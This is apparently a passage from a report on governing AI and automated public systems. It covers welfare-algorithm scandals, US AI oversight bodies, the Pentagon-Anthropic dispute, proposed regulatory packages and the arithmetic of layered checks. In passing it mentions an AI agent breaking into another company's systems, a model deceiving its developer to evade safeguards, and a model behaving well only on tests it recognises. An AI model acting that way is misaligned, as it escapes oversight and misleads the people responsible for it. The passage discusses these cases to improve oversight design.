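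Several overseers noticed the problem with Robodebt. From March 2017 tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor applied the rulings to other people. A Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme that June, but the government continued it. The scheme stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. A class action then produced refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission, which called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", began in 2022 after an election had brought the other party to power, and a new government has much less to fear from an inquiry into the old one.

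Exams in England had been cancelled because of the pandemic. Teachers supplied a grade and a rank order for each subject, but Ofqual, the exam regulator, set final grades mostly from the rank order and the school's results in earlier years. A brilliant student was therefore unlikely to get the top grade at a school where nobody had recently got it. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools. Students received their results on 13 August 2020, and the government abandoned the formula on 17 August.

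Political pressure reversed the grades in four days but took years to resolve the benefits scandals, although claimants lost far more than students. Every student learned the result on the same morning, and many had university places at stake that week. Claimants were accused of owing money or committing fraud one at a time, by letter, and such accusations discourage people from going to a newspaper. Political accountability works fastest for people who are numerous, visible and easy to sympathise with, so an organisation that relies on it to protect an unpopular minority should expect it to work slowly.

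The exam case also shows that the person who made the political choice can escape blame. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, which put the credibility of the grades ahead of fairness to individual students. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, while Williamson stayed in office for another year.

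### SyRI, where a court acted first

SyRI was a Dutch government system that could combine 17 categories of personal data, including records of work, tax, housing and debt, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Authorities aimed it at poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued the state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

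Parliament had approved SyRI with hardly any debate. The organisations could challenge the law itself, before SyRI had grown anywhere near the size of Robodebt. Unlike Amato, they did not need to show that the system had wrongly accused a particular person. This kind of challenge is possible only in countries where organisations can sue in the public interest and a right can override legislation.

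But the court left open whether the state may search combined data for fraud under a better law. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law on data sharing between public bodies and some private ones, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Votes, registers, assessments and audits

Some governments have tried to make political oversight earlier and more regular. The strictest arrangement requires a vote before purchase. Since Santa Clara County in California adopted the idea in 2016, more than 20 American cities and counties have required elected members to approve surveillance technology before the police or other departments can use it. Departments usually have to publish rules for its use and report on it every year. In 2019, San Francisco also banned its own departments from using face recognition.

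These laws give elected members real authority to stop the use of a technology, but they depend on departments to declare what they have. Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found that city employees sometimes didn't recognise that a technology they were declaring relied on algorithms. Police have also found ways round the bans. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run face recognition searches for them. Voters can also loosen the rules. In March 2024, San Franciscans passed a measure that lets police try new surveillance technology for a year before the city's elected supervisors approve a policy for it.

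Public registers are a milder form of oversight. Amsterdam and Helsinki began publishing lists of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national register in 2022. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 entries by January 2025. Registers are also useful only if people read them. A claimant who receives a debt letter is unlikely to look up the algorithm, so the main users will probably be journalists, campaigners and legislators' staff.

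Canada requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use a system that makes or helps make decisions about people. A questionnaire sorts systems into four levels, and the duties increase with the level. At the top two, a human must make the final decision. Departments assess their own systems, but they must publish the results. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden listed about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government, when departments had published only 18 assessments. Many of the tools may fall outside the rule, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

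Audit offices have produced the most useful findings, because they can demand records and report to a legislature instead of a minister. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed its basic requirements. Two years later, 70 public bodies reported 433 AI systems to the court. Only about 5% of the systems were in the public register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. For such findings to have an effect, a committee must still be willing to call in the minister and ask what has changed since last time.

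The benefits office could combine these cheaply. The council would vote on the fraud model before the office bought it, set an expiry date for the permission, and have the city auditor report error rates before the renewal vote. The expiry date makes the people who want to keep the system responsible for getting it renewed. Without one, critics would have to find time on a crowded agenda to challenge it.

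### Political influence over the American testing centre

All these arrangements depend on politicians wanting to find problems. Politicians sometimes have reasons to avoid finding them, and sometimes the government's own use of AI needs oversight.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for the US government. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited those advisers to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

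ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre lost one director within days of hiring him in April and his successor a few months later. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

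The move is defensible because senior officials may not read warnings from a small, leaderless unit inside a large department, and a place near the president could bring it attention and money. If a test revealed that a model could help to build a weapon, officials who can reach the president in an hour would be valuable. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, and staff losses might explain some of the silence. But when a testing body doesn't publish, outsiders have enough reason to worry because they can't distinguish a clean result from a suppressed one.

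Congress now has fewer ways to protect such a body. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old doctrine that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo reads the ruling as weakening expert government in an attempt to make it clearer whom voters should blame. CAISSI never had that protection, and after *Slaughter* Congress can't simply provide it by turning CAISSI into an independent commission.

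### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic raises a different problem because the government was the customer. Anthropic's contracts let American defence and intelligence agencies use its Claude models for most purposes, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

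On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

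The Pentagon mainly argued that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. It also pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Officials said this made them doubt whether the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law, and that it had no means of switching Claude off inside military systems. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

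Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A military procurement statute with a narrow definition of risk | A 2018 supply-chain security act with a broader one |
| **Result** | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
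| **Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk?** | No | Yes, and the law requires no bad motive |
| **Free speech** | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But she found the much wider punishment of Anthropic unlawful, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company. She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product and officials kept negotiating with the company after the ban. She also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

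The appeals court considered what Anthropic could do and disregarded its intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the rulings conflict less about what counts as a risk than the headlines suggested, though they do conflict about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) takes its title from the majority's answer to the free speech claim.

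Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers, though CCIA is a trade association that backed Anthropic in court.

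Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

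The courts are deciding what the Pentagon may do to a supplier, not whether the military should use AI to watch Americans or to kill without human approval. Hegseth has a point that a company shouldn't settle such questions through its terms of use. Anthropic is unelected, and another supplier could offer looser terms. But if Anthropic is right that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI, then allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the Pentagon, which wants the tool. Congress is the body that could set a limit binding on both Anthropic and the Pentagon.

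### What to leave to politicians and what to keep from them

A legislature needs to vote on any state use of AI against people who can't refuse it, such as in policing, welfare checks, surveillance and war. A minister's approval isn't enough, because the minister runs the department that benefits. The legislature should vote before the state buys the system, and the law should name forbidden uses as well as permitted ones.

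Choices about who gains and who loses also need a political decision. If the benefits office lowers the score at which it flags a claim, it will catch more fraud but also stop rent money for more honest claimants. Better statistics can reduce both kinds of error, but they cannot determine how many honest claimants it is fair to burden for each fraud caught. If elected politicians don't make that choice openly, they leave it to the supplier that sets the default score, or to a regulator acting on a minister's letter.

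Dealing with concentrated power also requires political decisions, because a legislature can tax a dominant company, restrict what the state buys from it or pass a law to break it up. But a governing majority that benefits from an AI company's help has little reason to do any of this. It helps to give the minority its own powers, as in Germany, where a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force a parliamentary inquiry. Independent courts and a press that can obtain documents matter for the same reason, and all three were needed in the Dutch and Australian cases.

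Bodies insulated from politics should test whether models are dangerous, decide individuals' cases and audit the government's own systems. Their findings shouldn't change with an election or with a company's standing at the White House. Each body needs a budget that no single minister can cut, a head with a fixed term, and a legal duty to publish its findings on a set date. In the United States, Congress can no longer protect the head of an executive agency from being fired by the president, but it could give some of the testing to the Government Accountability Office, its own audit body, whose head serves for 15 years. That office could inspect and publish but not order a company to stop, because the Supreme Court has ruled that officials whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. An agency that answers to the president would still have to give that order, but the president's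 staff could no longer keep the test results to themselves.

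## Combinations that have been proposed or tried

A body that tests a model and another that can order a company to stop using it form a small combination of overseers. Governments, companies and scholars have designed larger ones. Two are in operation. California's law SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the White House accord is a set of promises that six companies signed in September 2026. Three others are proposals: a federal law that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026, a market of licensed private regulators, and a federal agency that would license powerful models.

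| Package | Who designs the safeguards? | Who checks them? | Who can stop a model? | Penalty | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (in force) | The developer | State officials, from the developer's own documents and reports | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| **White House accord** (signed) | The developer | Its own staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | The developer | None | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking |
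| **Amodei's outline** (proposed) | The developer, to a level an agency accepts | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government | Fines tied to worldwide revenue, in Anthropic's earlier plan | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, national security |
| **Private regulators** (proposed) | The developer, under its regulator's rules | A private regulator, which the government supervises | The private regulator or the government | Set by the regulator, which can lose its own licence | Any risk with an outcome that somebody can measure |
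| **Licensing agency** (proposed) | The developer, to meet licence conditions | The agency | The agency | Loss of the licence, and lawsuits | General-purpose models and high-risk uses such as face recognition |

The developer designs the safeguards in every package, because nobody else knows the system well enough. The packages differ most in who has the authority to stop the system, and in the two that exist, the developer keeps it. The first three packages concentrate on catastrophes and would not help the woman whose benefit the fraud model stopped. None of the five is designed to address concentration of power.

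### California's SB 53 and its relatives

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California can fine a company for not following its own framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

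Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, makes the case for the law's design. It argues that legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their safeguards, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim.

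So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It requires no outside audit and gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs stronger evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the danger that AI will fully automate AI research. Their report doesn't measure whether the law has made any model safer, and after less than a year it would be hard to tell.

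The law's definitions leave a gap in incident reporting. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round safeguards counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, as happened to Hugging Face, may therefore not count.

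The fines are also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably matter more to such a company than the maximum fine for one violation.

One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the subject. The report discloses these affiliations, and it criticises the law in ways that a developer would not obviously want to.

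New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A shorter deadline helps only once a company knows it has something to report. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing, and neither a 72-hour nor a 15-day reporting deadline would have shortened that time. Illinois has added the yearly outside audit that California left out.

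In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing these three state laws into federal law and then barring states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the plan described the bar on state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors the federal system would need. If Congress enacted the bar first, states would lose their powers before the federal system worked.

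### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments. Each company should have:

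1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

This is close to the three lines model that banks use, with an outside auditor added. It also covers training, whereas it is unclear whether the EU's power to withdraw a model from the market does.

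The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some deadlines with a White House task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor is meant to check.

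Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A state attorney general might argue that a company that breaks such a public promise has misled its customers, but the case would be slow and uncertain.

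The accord's defenders can fairly reply that Congress had passed nothing, and that six rivals agreed to the same structure within weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, and the text allows for turning the measures into law later. The accord might also make those laws easier to write, because the companies will already have auditors and committees.

The internal layers still depend on executives listening to staff. Duball relays a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the report, the company ignored those concerns while executives pressed for faster testing. The accord would let those staff take their concerns to the new internal team but would give them no protection from dismissal. The board committee will help them only if it hears from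 staff directly as well as through management.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Amodei supported and signed the accord, but two months later he asked for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

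Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model. Most importantly, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

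The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help develop its successors. Amodei had considered controlling the wider pace by limiting the computing power companies use for research. He now prefers capability thresholds, under which a qualified agency would block any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. In *AI*, a newsletter on the technology business, Parekh (2026) describes the combined effect as close to a "license to train".

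Anthropic has adopted a voluntary waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei suggests for everyone. The difference shows how long a company thinks it can wait while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but Parekh points out that they specified no role for government and no enforcement.

The essay leaves states free to go further in most areas. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had accepted that a federal law could replace state rules on the safety functions that law covered. Amodei also wants injured people to keep their right to sue, even if the company complied with every regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points but calls the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

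The company's June framework would tie fines to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Such fines could deter a large developer far better than SB 53's fixed maximum. But the proposal may not become law soon. Although Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, one of the professors Stanton interviewed expects the president to veto any AI regulation they pass.

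### Are the largest companies writing their own rules?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), which summarizes Axios reporting. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) similarly suggests that the companies may want rules that secure their market position and keep out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf supports regulation but objects to letting the industry supervise itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

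Outsiders can ask who would gain from each part of the plan, even though they can't settle the companies' motives. If risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators cost every frontier developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 4% for one with $500 million. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. There are security reasons for both measures, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

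Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading companies. The waiting period for much stronger models would apply first to whichever company has one. Keeping lawsuits and stricter state laws would expose large companies to costs that they could have asked Congress to remove. The plan therefore doesn't look like a simple attempt to shut out rivals, although a weak law based on it could still shut them out if Congress kept the fixed costs and dropped the rest.

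Capture is more likely later, when an agency has to decide what counts as a dangerous capability and most of the people who understand the question work for the companies. The agency would need its own testers, limits on staff moving to and from developers, and published reasons for its decisions. The accord already has this problem, because its signatories have agreed to meet regularly and write the safety standards themselves.

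### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a different answer to the shortage of expertise in government. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private companies to achieve them. An AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would write and enforce detailed rules and inspect its clients. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper or more effective methods. The government would supervise them and revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

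A city might require that the benefits office's fraud model flag no more than 1% of honest claimants. One private regulator might meet this limit by testing the model every week, and another by making caseworkers check every flag. The city would only need to count wrong flags to see which method worked. Private regulators could also pay enough to hire people away from AI companies, which few governments can do.

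Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories chose lenient auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. US regulators had recognised the main agencies, yet many securities with the highest rating collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent lenient regulation by measuring results and withdrawing regulators' licences.

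Regulatory markets work only if the government sees each regulator's results in time to act on them. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, while a lax competitor's clients have a 1% chance. The strict regulator has a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe (0.999¹⁰), but the lax one still has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). The government would probably see two clean records, and developers would see that one regulator was cheaper. Regulatory markets are therefore much better suited to discrimination and everyday errors than to the rare disasters that most worry frontier developers.

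No government has tried the full scheme for AI, though California's planned standards for independent verification organisations are a partial step towards it.

### A licensing agency

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent federal agency license companies that build advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The agency could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI could also sue.

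The framework never became law. Its main advantage is that delay costs the company money instead of endangering the public, so the company has a reason to produce good evidence quickly. Its disadvantages are also considerable, since the agency would need tests that predict how a general-purpose model will behave, which nobody has yet, and a start-up might run out of money while it waited. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for a licensing agency four months earlier, which led critics to make the same charge of regulatory capture that Sacks now makes against Amodei.

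The United States may already have a form of licensing without an agency or clear rules. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but did not publish it. Using export controls this way gives the government strong control over a developer, but the developer can't know in advance what it must do to keep its model available. The public also can't tell whether officials acted because of a security risk or for some other reason. A licensing law would at least require officials to state the conditions.

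### How much protection do extra layers add?

Most of these packages rely on several checks, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous faults, and their misses are independent, 0.8% of those faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will get past all three.

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of faults, and half of each check's misses have a common cause. All three then miss the same 10% of faults. Each misses another 10% for its own reasons, and all three of these separate misses coincide in only about 0.1% of cases (0.1³). Roughly 101 faults in 1,000 therefore get through, compared with eight if all the misses were independent.

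| Number of checks | Faults missed if checks are independent | Faults missed if half of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

In the last column, a third and fourth check add almost nothing. Halving the shared misses from 10% to 5%, while each check still misses 20% overall, would cut the combined miss rate for three checks to about 5.3% (0.05 + 0.15³). Someone with money for one more auditor should therefore first find out what the existing checks have in common.

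| Common cause | How the checks fail together | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The same data | Staff, auditor and regulator all read logs that omit one system | Let one of them collect its own evidence |
| The same tests | A model recognises a well-known test and behaves well for all of them | Have one assessor write new tests and keep them secret |
| The same funder | The developer pays both the auditor and the evaluator | Pay at least one from a public fund or levy |
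| The same AI grader | All of them use one model to judge answers, and it overlooks the same fault | Have people check a random sample |

Using another company's AI as the grader may not be enough to catch a model's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

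By this reasoning, the accord's four layers offer less protection than four independent checks would. The board committee mostly reads reports from the other three, so it can insist on repairs but will rarely discover a fault itself. The internal team and the outside auditor may both depend on the company's own monitoring. If that monitoring has a gap, as it did at OpenAI, both could miss the same escape.

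The calculation also assumes that somebody will act on a single alarm. If a company stops a model only when all three checks find the same fault, it will act on just 51% of dangerous faults (0.8³), compared with 80% if it relied on one check. But acting on any alarm delays more safe models. If each check wrongly flags 5% of safe models, three independent checks will hold up about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). That rate is reasonable when the possible harm is permanent and a delay lasts a few days, but probably too high for small updates to the benefits office's software.

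### When overseers want different things

Extra overseers can also do damage by giving contradictory orders. Jonathan Koppell named this "multiple accountabilities disorder" in *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), a study of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. He found that calls for accountability could mean five different things: being open, facing consequences, obeying whoever is in charge, following rules, or meeting the needs of the people served. The US government had a contract with ICANN and expected it to comply, while internet users and businesses around the world expected it to respond to them. Koppell argued that an organisation which tries to be accountable in every sense may switch between them and satisfy nobody.

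The benefits office could easily develop the same disorder. The city's finance director wants it to catch more fraud, while the ombudsman wants fewer honest claimants to lose their payments. A privacy official orders staff to delete claimants' records after three months, but the auditor who checks for discrimination needs a year of them. Each request is reasonable, but unless somebody has the authority to rank them, the manager will probably satisfy whoever complained most recently.

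Koppell's problem arises when several bodies can each order the office to change the same system, not merely when several bodies examine it. Three auditors can all inspect the fraud model without interfering with one another, and they will miss less if they use different evidence. A city could let many overseers inspect a system and publish their findings, but give one of them the final decision when their demands conflict, with a court available for appeals. For an urgent stop, it is safer to let any one of several people give the order than to reserve that power for one.

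In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that additional regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI, and describes four ways this could happen. New rules spread authority among compliance, legal, risk and technology departments until nobody clearly owns a decision. Organisations set up committees that look good to regulators but can't veto anything. They buy compliance tools and AI from outside suppliers, so they remain accountable for systems that somebody else controls. Layers of approval and fear of liability slow people down when they need to act quickly.

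All four are plausible, and some resemble failures that have already happened. But Frimpong offers no evidence that regulation causes them. Frimpong describes the paper as theoretical and its propositions as exploratory, and asks other researchers to test them. The paper cites earlier work in which Frimpong and Botchey found that AI governance roles in organisations are often advisory and short of resources. That shows weak oversight, but oversight might have been even weaker with fewer rules. A proper test would compare similar organisations under lighter and heavier regulation, and measure how long each takes to stop a faulty system.

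The cases where somebody measured or investigated what happened give the hypothesis little support. In Gujarat, stricter auditing made factories pollute less, though measuring waste water is much simpler than controlling an AI model. At OpenAI, responsibility was unclear and staff acted slowly in a part of the company where few outside rules clearly applied, so regulation can hardly have been the main reason. Frimpong does not oppose regulation, and recommends that regulators check whether an organisation has somebody with the technical access and authority to suspend a system, and give that more weight than the organisation's policies and committees.

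## Assigning bodies to risks: a table and two worked cases

Every arrangement needs somebody with the authority to suspend the system, but an engineer who can halt a runaway agent is the wrong person to judge a biased hiring tool. The table below names a lead and a second overseer for each of six risks, based on how visible, fast, reversible and measurable the harm usually is, whether its victims know about it, and who profits from it. The second overseer checks the lead and steps in if the lead fails to act. Each should collect their own evidence, because a second check adds little when both can miss the same fault. "Minimum control" is the strongest power that at least one of them must hold, on the scale from asking to punishing.

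| Risk | Lead overseer | Second overseer | Minimum control | Reason | Main way it fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination in decisions** | Regulator with inspectors | Outside assessor whom the regulator assigns | Require changes | Victims seldom know, but the records show the harm | The regulator waits for complaints | Analogy with pollution audits; evidence from New York of what fails |
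| **Unsafe products** | Product regulator | Courts | Stop | Some faults appear only in use | The regulator relies on the company's account | Evidence for products with one task; analogy for general-purpose models |
| **Misuse for weapons or cyberattack** | Developer | Government security agency | Stop | The developer can block an account at once | Attackers switch to a model nobody monitors | Argument; experts disagree about the lead |
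| **Loss of control over agents** | Developer's on-call staff and risk officer | Outside assessor who can go to a regulator | Stop | Only insiders can act within minutes | Staff miss the warning, or give in to commercial pressure | Argument, plus one well-documented incident |
| **Harm from state use** | Legislature | Courts, with evidence from an audit office | Stop | The agency wants the tool, and people can't refuse it | Help reaches unpopular groups slowly | Evidence, mainly from Dutch and Australian scandals |
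| **Concentration of power** | Competition authority | Legislature, including its minority | Require changes | Companies won't restrain their own growth | The government gains from the company's power | Argument |

"Evidence" here means that somebody has observed overseers of AI or automated decisions succeed or fail. Where evidence exists, it is thin, because nobody in those cases compared different overseers for the same AI risk.

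The broadest analogy comes from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which examined nine American auditing regimes. Government bodies did more of the work themselves where outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risk was poorly understood, checking a company's claims was expensive, and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* therefore recommends that government bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, and that private firms do most audits of governance and security under public supervision. But it did not measure whether the audits work, so several industries could be dividing the work badly in the same way.

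The most serious disagreement is about misuse. Most experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed held developers highly responsible for it. One participant instead put deployers first, alongside developers of specialised systems, because deployers hold the access keys, run the networks and respond to incidents. There is also a good case for making the state responsible, since a private company has no mandate to decide which weapons knowledge is too dangerous to share, and cannot prosecute anyone. It is probably most workable to divide the job, so that the developer blocks accounts while a government agency tests for dangerous knowledge and decides when the developer must restrict access. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), it has no accounts left to block, and the state has to lead.

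More research may not end this dispute. Saeri and colleagues call disagreement about responsibility "largely normative", meaning that it depends on how people think blame should be assigned for causing, enabling or failing to prevent a harm. To address concentrated power, they look to competition policy, labour protections and governance arrangements instead of developers' safety teams. One of their participants warned that competition cases move slowly, which is a reason to make a legislature the second overseer.

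### A benefits office that scores 100,000 claims

Suppose the benefits office scores 100,000 claims a year, and 2% of them are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| **Not flagged** | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

About 75% of the flags are wrong (4,900 ÷ 6,500), even though the model clears 95% of honest claimants, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. The model is still useful, since a flagged claim is about 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random (24.6% against 2%). A flag is therefore enough reason to review a claim, but not to stop the claimant's rent money.

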